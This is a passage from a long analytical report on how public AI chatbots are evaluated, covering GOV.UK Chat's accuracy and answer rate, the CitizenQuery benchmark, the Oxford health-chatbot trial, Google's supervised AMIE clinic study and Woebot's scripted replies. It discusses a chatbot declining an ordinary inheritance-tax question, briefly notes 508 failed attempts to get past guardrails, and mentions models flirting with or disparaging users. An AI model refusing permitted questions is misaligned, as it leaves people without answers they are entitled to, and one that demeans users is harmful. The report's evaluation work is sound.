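During the soft launch, GDS made the chatbot available to app users without advertising it. In seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS saw "the same level of performance" as in the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS gave no performance figure and did not say how many answers it had checked. If all 15,000 questions had received answers and accuracy was still 90%, about 1,500 answers would have been substandard. The real number is smaller because some questions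 were out of scope and the chatbot left others unanswered. If half the questions were in scope, as the app pilot's 1,338 out of 2,670 might suggest, and the chatbot answered 88% of those, about 660 answers would have been substandard.

An overall average can also hide low accuracy on some subjects. Researchers whose benchmark is discussed below divide GOV.UK's guidance into 16 main subjects. If 1,338 answers were spread evenly, each subject would have about 84, and 90% accuracy on one subject would have a margin of error of 6.4 points either way. The subjects are probably not equally hard. If a fifth of the questions were about tax and the chatbot answered 75% of those accurately, it could still reach 90% overall by answering 94% of the rest accurately. Tax, driving and benefits were among the subjects people asked about most in the soft launch, so separate figures for each would be useful.

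### Answering more or answering better

A chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions, so its accuracy means little without its answer rate, the share of questions it answers. GDS reported an answer rate of 88% for questions in scope. It did not specify whether the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, but that is the natural reading. If so, out of every 100 questions that GOV.UK could answer, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get a substandard one and 12 get none.

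Suppose a more cautious version answered only 70 of the 100 questions but got 96% of those right. It would give 67 good answers and three bad ones. To choose between the versions, an operator has to decide how much harm a bad answer does. Count a good answer as worth 1, no answer as 0 and a bad answer as −c. Before rounding, the two versions score

present version: 79.2 − 8.8c

cautious version: 67.2 − 2.8c

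The two versions are equal at c = 2, so the cautious version is better if a bad answer does more than twice as much harm as a good answer does good. That seems likely for visas and tax, where a mistake can lead to a family losing its right to stay or to a penalty. It is less likely for office opening hours. An operator can use a different threshold for each type of question.

GDS has the same preference in principle. Its team wrote that a partial answer, or none, is better than misleading information. But refusals frustrate people. A reporter for the consumer organisation Which? asked the live chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got no answer, even after trying several wordings. GDS designed the chatbot not to give advice, so it may count such questions as out of scope, in which case they wouldn't lower the 88%, even though the people asking still get no answer.

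During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to get past the guardrails and trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and all of them failed. By the rule of three, up to about 1 in 170 such attempts could still succeed. The count may also leave out attempts that nobody noticed.

### Why satisfaction stayed the same

In the 2023 pilot, nearly 70% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot two years later, the figures were 73% and 64%. Over roughly the same period, GDS replaced the model twice, rebuilt the search and raised accuracy by 14 points, apparently without increasing satisfaction.

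The first explanation is that the survey was too small to show whether satisfaction had changed. Only 45 people answered it in the app pilot, so 73% is 33 people and 64% is 29. The confidence interval for satisfaction runs from about 50% to 78%. Satisfaction could have risen or fallen by up to 16 points since 2023 without a clear difference between the two surveys. The respondents also differed, because GDS invited the first group and recruited the second through Apple's system for trying unfinished apps. The web pilot's 576 survey responses would have been a better basis for comparison, but GDS did not include a satisfaction rate from them in its summary.

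Even a large survey might have shown little change, because users who don't know the rules can't tell whether an answer is accurate, though they do notice how long it takes. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and when GDS had 144 people try answers at four simulated speeds, satisfaction rose with speed. GDS acknowledged that the newest models were more powerful but slower, and that it had chosen accuracy over speed. That choice may have lowered satisfaction somewhat.

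Showing each answer while the model is still writing it would make the wait feel shorter, and users liked this in tests. But the second guardrail checks the whole answer before anyone sees it, so GDS would have to redesign it first. Otherwise, a user could read a bad sentence before the guardrail rejected it.

Testers' expectations may have risen too. GDS cited figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that 54% of adults now use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. A website that answered questions in plain English was a novelty in 2023, but by late 2025 most testers could compare it with ChatGPT.

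User satisfaction would have been a poor basis for deciding whether to release the chatbot. If GDS had relied on it in 2023, it could have launched the GPT-3.5 version, which had almost the same ratings.

### Trusting the crown

The Government Digital Service (GDS) found early on that a warning about errors can have little effect when a chatbot carries an official name. Some people in the 2023 pilot dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three mistaken beliefs found in later research. Some users thought answers could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, or were confident that they would spot any error.

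GDS tried a short warning on the start page and then a separate page of warnings, but neither worked well enough. For the web pilot, it put the warnings in the chat itself, as messages that appeared one after another. These explained that the chatbot could confidently state something false, and the user had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". GDS also gave the chatbot an avatar and an emoji and called it experimental, so that it would look less like the official site.

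Afterwards, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. That was much higher than before, though part of the rise may be because GDS had slightly changed the wording of the question. About one participant in five still did not understand this after reading a warning that had taken months to design.

The app has less room, so the Government Digital Service (GDS) condensed the three introductory messages into one, removed the avatar from replies, and put the reminder to check answers on one of three opening screens (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). Shorter warnings are easier to read, and these may work as well as the old version, but GDS did not repeat the 80% measurement in that post. It also reported that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government tool, which could lead them to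 trust it more than they should.

GOV.UK Chat puts "check this answer" links below each answer, leading to the pages that the model used. The links began as a list of sources for the team's own use, until testers started following them. They are an advantage over MyCity, which often gave no links. But GDS found that people took them as a sign of credibility, so they may raise trust even among those who never open them. Readers can use the links to check "twice" quickly, but to notice a missing exception, they have to read the whole page and know which details apply.

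Answers may also become less accurate in longer conversations. The official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), tells users that they will get more accurate answers if they clear their earlier messages before asking about something new. This fits Laban and colleagues' findings on tasks spread over several messages. The advice is useful, but GDS can't assume that many people will read it before using the chatbot. The software could offer to start a new conversation when the subject changes.

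### The official case for release

GDS argued that the chatbot saves people time, that its accuracy is in line with industry benchmarks and better than that of widely used consumer assistants on government questions, and that its safeguards work. The comparison with consumer assistants is the strongest part of the argument, because people will ask ChatGPT about their benefits whatever the government does. GDS did not publish the scores behind that comparison.

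The evidence on saving time is mixed. In 2023 GDS did not compare the chatbot with GOV.UK's search. In the transparency record it wrote that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing the site but only "comparable" to search, although users found it a better starting point for exploring a subject. If that is right, the chatbot mainly helps people who would otherwise browse or telephone, which matters because government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day.

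Before the launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, claimed that the chatbot was far more accurate than "the human context" and described it to The Times as "tested to essentially destruction", according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* (2026). GDS's accounts of the pilots give no error rate for helpline staff, so nobody outside can check the comparison. Comparing a chatbot with staff would be worthwhile, and Singapore's guidance recommends it when there is no obvious pass mark. But *The model is not the service* points out that a telephone adviser can ask for missing details, look at the person's records or pass the case to a specialist. A fair test would compare what callers and chatbot users ended up doing.

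In February a peer asked how accurate the chatbot's information was. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied on 9 March that the government assessed this through structured user testing and independent evaluation, and that the chatbot had withstood every attempt to get round its safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her reply gave no accuracy figure, but GDS published the 90% on its blog a week later.

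### The Open Data Institute's benchmark

The most systematic outside evidence comes from the Open Data Institute, a non-profit research body, and its partners. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes their test set, CitizenQuery-UK, which has 22,066 questions with answers. The researchers had a language model write questions and ideal answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, as people of different ages, incomes and regions might ask. They based the style on online forum posts to make the questions sound natural. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs twice.

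They then put questions to 11 models and scored the answers with a measure that rewards a model for covering the right facts and penalises it for adding others. Software splits the ideal answer and the model's answer into single claims, and an LLM judge counts how many of the model's claims the ideal answer supports. If the ideal answer contains eight facts and the model makes ten claims, seven of them supported, its precision is 7/10 and its recall 7/8. The score combines the two:

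F1 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.875 / (0.7 + 0.875) = 0.78

Without examples to imitate, the models had average scores between 0.75 and 0.87, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored highest. No model declined more than 1.4% of questions, while GOV.UK Chat left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered.

Scores varied widely around the averages. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81 on 500 questions. A model that scored 0.96 on 84% of answers and zero on the other 16% would have the same median and average, and a similar spread. So most answers were probably excellent and a sizeable minority nearly worthless, though some of the failures may be due to the test rather than the model. A user could not tell from the average which kind of answer they had received. The Open Data Institute gives examples of bad answers. One model wrote that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires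 a court order, and another offered a pregnant woman in Scotland a grant that does not exist there.

The scores seem too high. Haiku made on average about 17 more claims than the ideal answer contained, and it could only score 0.87 if the judge accepted at least 77% of its claims. If the ideal answer had ten facts, the judge must have found about 21 of Haiku's 27 claims in it. Either Haiku repeated itself a lot, which the researchers did observe in some answers, or the judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, accepted claims that the ideal answer did not contain. The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand and were satisfied with the judge. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the models tested, so it judged its own answers, and it came third.

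The benchmark did not test GOV.UK Chat. The models answered from their training, without GOV.UK passages to draw on, and the score gives partial credit where GDS's measure gives none, so 0.87 and 90% cannot be compared. If anything, the benchmark supports GDS's argument that a chatbot tied to official guidance is safer than a general one. The study could help GDS most if GDS ran its own chatbot on the public questions, had a person check the judge, and published the result.

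The researcher Richard Pope argued at the benchmark's launch that public AI projects should start small, grow gradually and share what they learn, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. GDS did the first two thoroughly and shared what it learned better than most.

### Testing the live chatbot

After the launch, several outsiders tested the chatbot on tax, where a missing condition can change the answer. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a charity initiative, asked it common questions in May 2026 and published the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot gave a full and useful answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But it said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face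 a large bill.

Another question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter fuel payment. The chatbot replied "No", although the rule depends on total income, and other earnings could take the person over the £35,000 limit. Later in its reply, it suggested checking this, but LITRG worried that people would stop at the first line.

The Times reportedly asked what would happen to tax-free childcare if an income of £99,000 rose by £1,000. The chatbot replied that the person would remain eligible and that no upper limit affected them. The scheme does have a limit, £100,000 of adjusted income. The person might still have qualified, but the reply left out a limit they needed to know about. Which? found that a reply to a landlord left out important details, including that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

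LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was small. The published examples can't give an error rate, but they do show what the errors can look like. Most of these answers were fluent and drew on official guidance but left out a condition, an error that GDS's completeness criterion was written to catch. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot draws on general guidance but not on HMRC's detailed manuals, which may be one reason for the omissions.

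A person who acts on a wrong answer will probably bear the cost. Which? explains that HMRC is bound by its own mistaken advice only in narrow circumstances, and that users are unlikely to escape a penalty if the app has repeatedly told them to check the guidance. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case took nearly the opposite view. LITRG advises users to take screenshots, as Jake Moffatt did in that case.

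### A wider release

The app had 563,000 registered users around the time of the release, and they have to opt in to the chatbot, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The 7,800 people who tried it in the first seven weeks were a little over 1% of them. In August GDS said its next task was to help people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI. These people may also be less used to doubting a chatbot's answers.

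Releasing the chatbot on the website would be a much bigger step, since the site had more than 11 million visitors a week in 2024. If 1% of them asked one question each, and the chatbot kept its present answer rate and accuracy, it would give nearly 10,000 substandard answers a week. GDS is also exploring a chatbot that carries out simple transactions. A parent who gets an incomplete answer about childcare can check the link that comes with it, but a mistaken application might go through before the parent has read anything.

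## Health advice: a trial with the public and a supervised clinic study

The experts who graded GOV.UK Chat judged its answers to whatever people had typed, not whether people had asked the right question or what they did after reading the answer. Both matter a great deal in medicine, because patients often don't know which of their symptoms is the important one. By 2024 about one American adult in six was asking a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to a survey cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

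In a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, members of the public used chatbots without supervision. Google was more cautious with its medical chatbot AMIE, which talked to 100 patients of a Boston clinic while a doctor watched every conversation.

### 1,298 people and ten scenarios

For the Oxford trial, three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

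The 1,298 participants were adults in Britain, recruited through the research website Prolific and paid £2.25 each. They read up to two scenarios each, as if the symptoms were their own, and said which service they needed and which conditions had led them to that choice. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most turned to a search engine or a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The trial ran from August to October 2024 and collected 600 responses from each group.

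The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 47% | no detectable difference from chatbot users |

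The 47% is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which works out at 47% if a third of chatbot users named one. Chatbot users did significantly worse than the control group on this question, although Bean and colleagues write in their abstract that chatbot users did no better. Chatbot users were also less likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

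The groups chose the right level of care about equally often, 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing. The observed differences were under two percentage points, but with 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed a true benefit or harm of five points. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. On a university web page, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". Their results support this for naming conditions but not for choosing care, which matters more to someone who is ill.

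The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, so a longer list had a better chance. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have named more. Even when given every detail, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, suggests a reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. She says models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports and get much less practice at the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make on the job.

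### Where the information was lost

A chatbot can miss a condition when a patient leaves out an important symptom, and a patient can overlook a correct suggestion. To see how often each happened, the researchers searched every conversation for the names of conditions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 66% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%. The average was about 69%, compared with 95% when the models had the whole scenario. But fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers contained a relevant condition, so about half or more of the people whose chatbot had mentioned one left it out.

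Participants had little to help them choose among a chatbot's suggestions. A chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The researchers also read 30 conversations in full, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message lacked information that the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. With so few conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

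The most alarming example involves two people with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding on the surface of the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It suggested to one that this might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. It told the other to go to the emergency room. Bean and colleagues point out that only the second person had written that the headache came on suddenly. Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences", but sudden onset is a classic warning sign of a haemorrhage, so the first person had left out one of the most important facts in the scenario. Even without that fact, GPT-4o's reply to the first person was dangerous, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which it mentioned to the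 second person. A doctor would have asked when the headache started.

Some of the failures clearly came from the models. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person supplied more details, similar to what Laban and colleagues found with tasks spread over several messages. In two others, the model focused on an unimportant phrase such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave someone in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. People sometimes corrected such mistakes, as when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and the user guided it back to the right conclusion.

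The University of Oxford's press statement *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to chatbots giving inaccurate and inconsistent information. The transcripts point at least as much to a breakdown in communication. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models have the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice out of them. Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists using AI read X-rays less well than the AI alone, and another in which doctors using a language model diagnosed less accurately than the model alone.

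People who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care, yet they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed these problems.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Most medical chatbots are tested on exam questions long before patients use them, usually with MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. To see whether MedQA scores would have predicted their results, Bean and colleagues selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions from their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right.

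The exam scores also didn't show which scenarios people would find hardest. The evidence for this is weaker, because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on brain haemorrhage, so a single question could move a score by 10 to 17 percentage points. This doesn't affect the main result that the models' exam scores were nearly always well above what people scored with the models' help.

Simulated patients ought to be more realistic, since they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient. They gave it the scenario and told it to use plain language, not to invent symptoms, and to act like someone without medical knowledge. It then talked to one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in all.

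The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their score on conditions was lower than the 94.9% the models reached alone, but still at least 26 points higher than people's. They chose the right level of care as often as the models alone, so a team relying on them would have seen no problem on that measure.

A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were difficult. To check this, the researchers plotted people's scores on each scenario against the simulated patients' scores and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that people's scores rose point for point with the simulated ones. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. At 0.33, when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people would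 score only about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship. Each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide, between 0.25 and 0.51. A moderate relationship is possible in some cases, but none of the ranges comes near 1.

The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Ten such conversations provide little more information than one, so a team that ran thousands could get a very narrow confidence interval around an inaccurate estimate.

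Simulated patients are still an inexpensive way to find faults, and Google used them to refine AMIE's instructions. A newer model told to be vague, forgetful or frightened might imitate people better than the GPT-4o patient did, but its developers would have to compare it with real people, as Bean and colleagues did, before relying on it.

### Acting a part, with models that are now old

The participants were acting out made-up cases, not describing their own illnesses. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients might do better or worse than the participants did. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without having to find that detail in a page of text, but may be in too much pain to type carefully. Because all four groups were role-playing, the comparison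 between them is more trustworthy than the absolute percentages. The trial slightly favored the chatbots because the researchers replaced 98 participants when the model failed to respond, whereas a real patient would have been left without an answer.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o was already more than a year behind the leading models when the paper came out in February 2026, and OpenAI had retired the version used in the trial. A company spokesperson told the New York Times that newer models made far fewer errors on health questions, including urgent ones, and were roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If these figures, which come from OpenAI's internal data, are right, newer models should do better with people who leave out symptoms, but follow-up questions would help less when people see the right condition in a list and choose another.

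Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. In a study that Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, describes on its website, researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases a little at a time, starting with age, sex and symptoms and adding examination findings and laboratory results later. The models usually reached the correct final diagnosis, but each failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Someone at home with a headache has no laboratory results, so they need the list of possible diagnoses. But this study also tested the models without patients, so it can't show how well people would do with them.

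Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with newer models yet. A repeat would also need to account for changes in the control group's usual sources. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results in autumn 2024, but today many people who searched the web would read generated text too.

Logs from real use are plentiful but lack the data needed to determine how reliable a chatbot must be before release. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions from Symptomate, a public website where people choose between a fixed questionnaire and a chat with a language model. The logs record the symptoms, the advice and what users said they would do next. But users picked their own version, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the logs don't show what was actually wrong with anyone. According to the review *Mapping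 applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, the wider research on symptom advice also relies mainly on what people report or intend, and seldom on what they did.

### AMIE: actors first

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system from Google that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Google first tested it on trained actors who played patients from a brief, an established way of examining medical students. In one such study, specialists compared how AMIE and 21 primary care doctors managed long-term illness, without knowing which plans were AMIE's. Google reports that AMIE matched the doctors overall and that its plans were more precise and followed guidelines more closely. These early studies were somewhat unfair to the doctors, who had to consult by text chat, which is not how they normally work.

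Tests with actors can safely include emergencies and can present the same case to every doctor. But an actor has learned which facts matter and will supply them if the chatbot asks. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage of testing, with real patients at a large primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025.

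AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a general Google model with no special medical training. Following its instructions, it asked what the matter was, took a history, checked its provisional diagnoses with further questions, presented possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor, and finally answered any remaining questions. Throughout, it kept an updated summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a note of what it still needed to know. Before giving its assessment, it repeated its understanding of the case to the patient and invited corrections. This addresses the first failure in the Oxford trial, because the patient no longer has to know which symptoms to mention.

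### A doctor watching every conversation

The patients had already booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and the clinic's staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Participants also had to be at least 18, have English as their primary language and own a laptop or desktop computer. After the first ten patients, the study paused as planned while staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. The study then resumed without changes.

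Each patient talked to AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment. One of seven specially trained doctors watched the patient's screen over a video call, with their own camera and microphone off. The doctor had to interrupt the conversation in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
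- The doctor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

As soon as the chat ended, the same doctor talked to the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors or hallucinations. A different clinician, who could read AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand, then saw the patient at the appointment. Most of these clinicians were doctors, but 12 of the 100 patients saw nurse practitioners.

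This arrangement lets researchers study a system whose error rate is unknown while limiting how long any error can mislead a patient. It suits testing but not routine service, because it occupies a doctor for the whole conversation and AMIE is meant to save doctors time. Brodeur and colleagues mention forms of supervision that take less of a doctor's time. For Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes, so a patient may read an error but should soon be told about it. In another simulated study of AMIE, the system took the history but sent its diagnosis and plan only to a supervising doctor, so an error in either could reach the patient only if the doctor missed it.

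### What the supervisors and evaluators found

None of the supervisors had to stop a conversation, but they spoke to patients on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described the patient's past surgery as upcoming. The model's training data ended in January 2025 and the chats began in April, so it may not have had the current date.

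The surgery date is the only factual error that Brodeur and colleagues describe. They don't report how many errors supervisors corrected after the chats, and the supervisors' form covered safety interruptions. Other doctors who read the transcripts judged AMIE's explanations accurate in all 95 conversations they could rate for accuracy. They gave poor marks for a few incomplete histories, mostly about illnesses in the family. This is encouraging, but the doctors rated whole conversations, so it is not an error rate.

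Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended and decided each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 55 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (75%) and somewhere on its list for 88 (90%), and had not listed it for the other ten.

The diagnoses in the records were not entirely independent of AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, often that of the doctor at the appointment, who may have read AMIE's list first. In 57% of surveys from clinicians who had read AMIE's notes, the clinician thought the notes had probably or definitely changed what they did. If a doctor adopted a diagnosis AMIE had suggested, the study counted AMIE as correct for matching its own suggestion. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher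 for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, though their illnesses may also have been easier to recognise. Two of the study's authors decided whether AMIE's list matched the final diagnosis, and Google's parent company paid for the study.

Eight doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans alongside the clinicians', with three raters for each patient. Neither the patients nor the clinicians had seen AMIE's treatment plans. To hide who had written what, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had Gemini rewrite all the plans in one format. The table gives the number of patients, out of 98, for whom the typical rating was the highest of five.

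| | AMIE | Clinic | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 59 | 66 | No |
| Plan is appropriate | 64 | 74 | No |
| Plan is safe | 86 | 87 | No |
| Plan is practical | 73 | 91 | Yes |
| Plan is cost-effective | 66 | 86 | Yes |

The clinicians' plans were more practical and cheaper to carry out than AMIE's. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this to AMIE being unable to examine patients or read their records, so it had to allow for more possibilities. The clinicians could do both and also had AMIE's notes, so the study compared AMIE with clinicians who had its help.

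The study was also too small for "no clear difference" to show whether AMIE's plans are less safe than a doctor's. Raters marked the safety of two of AMIE's 98 plans as poor and none of the clinic's, but two in 98 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The blinding was imperfect too, since raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

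Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still better after the appointment. But patients filled in the post-chat survey after the supervising doctor had answered their questions and corrected any mistakes, so the doctor may account for some of the improvement. Fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Actors in the earlier studies had been more trusting, so the simulation was again too optimistic.

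### A hundred conversations without a stop

None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the clinic had used AMIE for all 1,452 urgent visits during the study, up to about 40 conversations could have needed stopping. The 3% bound also assumes that the system stayed the same throughout. After 50 patients, AMIE became slow, and the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the 50 conversations with each version only put its rate below about 6%.

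The count also covers only completed conversations. Of 114 patients who started, seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. Two more turned out during the chat to meet the exclusion criteria, one for pregnancy and the other for mental health, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their records. In a public service, nobody would be there to notice such cases.

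The exclusions limit how far the result applies to other patients. No participant needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise a brain haemorrhage, the case in which GPT-4o told an Oxford participant to lie down. Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. They knew a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from arguing with AMIE or trying to mislead it.

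At half an hour each, the 3,000 conversations needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take doctors 1,500 hours to watch. Supervisors could save time by watching only the conversations in which the system was unsure, but AMIE's confidence estimates would be a poor guide because they rose over the course of a conversation whether its diagnosis was right or wrong.

### What each design can justify

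The Oxford trial tested how people use a chatbot without help, and its scenarios included emergencies. Its poor results are strong evidence against presenting GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to the public as a way to decide whether to see a doctor. Good results would have been less decisive, because participants only acted out conditions such as gallstones. Wrong answers therefore harmed nobody, but the trial couldn't show what frightened people do. Bean and colleagues recommend increasingly realistic tests for systems that succeed with scenarios.

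They also don't settle how good a chatbot must be. Their comparison with people's usual sources suggests that it should be at least as useful as a search engine. That is a fair standard for a general chatbot, but a health service that recommended a chatbot in place of its telephone line would have to compare it with the nurses who answer the calls.

The AMIE study can justify the next supervised study, but not much more. It shows that patients will complete a conversation with AMIE, that clinicians find the notes useful, and that serious problems are not common enough to appear in most batches of 100. Brodeur and colleagues set four reasons for stopping a conversation but report no number of stops that would have counted against the system as a whole. The study also had no group of patients who went to the clinic without talking to AMIE first, so two of the Google researchers, Schaekermann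 and Karthikesalingam (2026), acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it does not support claims about how much AMIE improves on the usual procedure.

The AMIE study also did not measure the second failure in the Oxford trial, in which people received a good suggestion but did not use it. All 100 AMIE patients already had an appointment, which 98 kept, so nobody had to decide from AMIE's list alone whether to stay at home.

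Google's next study is meant to supply the missing comparison with standard practice. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the trial, which will recruit patients across the country with Included Health, an American company that provides care online. Google Research has since said that an ethics board approved the study. A good result would support using the system within that company's service, where clinicians can take over, but would not by itself justify giving it to people who have no doctor to turn to.

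Google has also built a version of AMIE that consults with patients over video and audio. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) reports a randomised study of this version, again in simulated consultations. The 100 conversations in Boston were all typed, so they are no evidence that the video version is safe. In August 2026 Google still called AMIE a research system that needed more study before clinics could use it.

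## Woebot and Therabot: trials of mental health chatbots

Unlike the patients who talked to AMIE, who all had an appointment at the clinic, many people who use a mental health app have no clinician to see afterwards. Woebot was one of the best-known of these apps, and in March 2024 the company behind it was still keeping generated replies out of the public version. Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). It guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and question negative thoughts.

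### Why Woebot's replies were scripted

In 2023, soon after Bing's chatbot professed love to a journalist, Woebot Health explained how Woebot chose its replies. The company's writers wrote every line Woebot could send, and its clinicians reviewed each one. Software classified what the user typed, and a large decision tree then selected the next line. For versions meant to treat an illness, the company also rated how closely the conversations followed established therapy.

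The company thought language models were not ready for mental health care, partly because they hallucinate. It was also troubled by reports of models flirting with users or telling them they were bad people, which a depressed person may already believe. A test of factual accuracy would not catch either behavior, because neither is a factual error.

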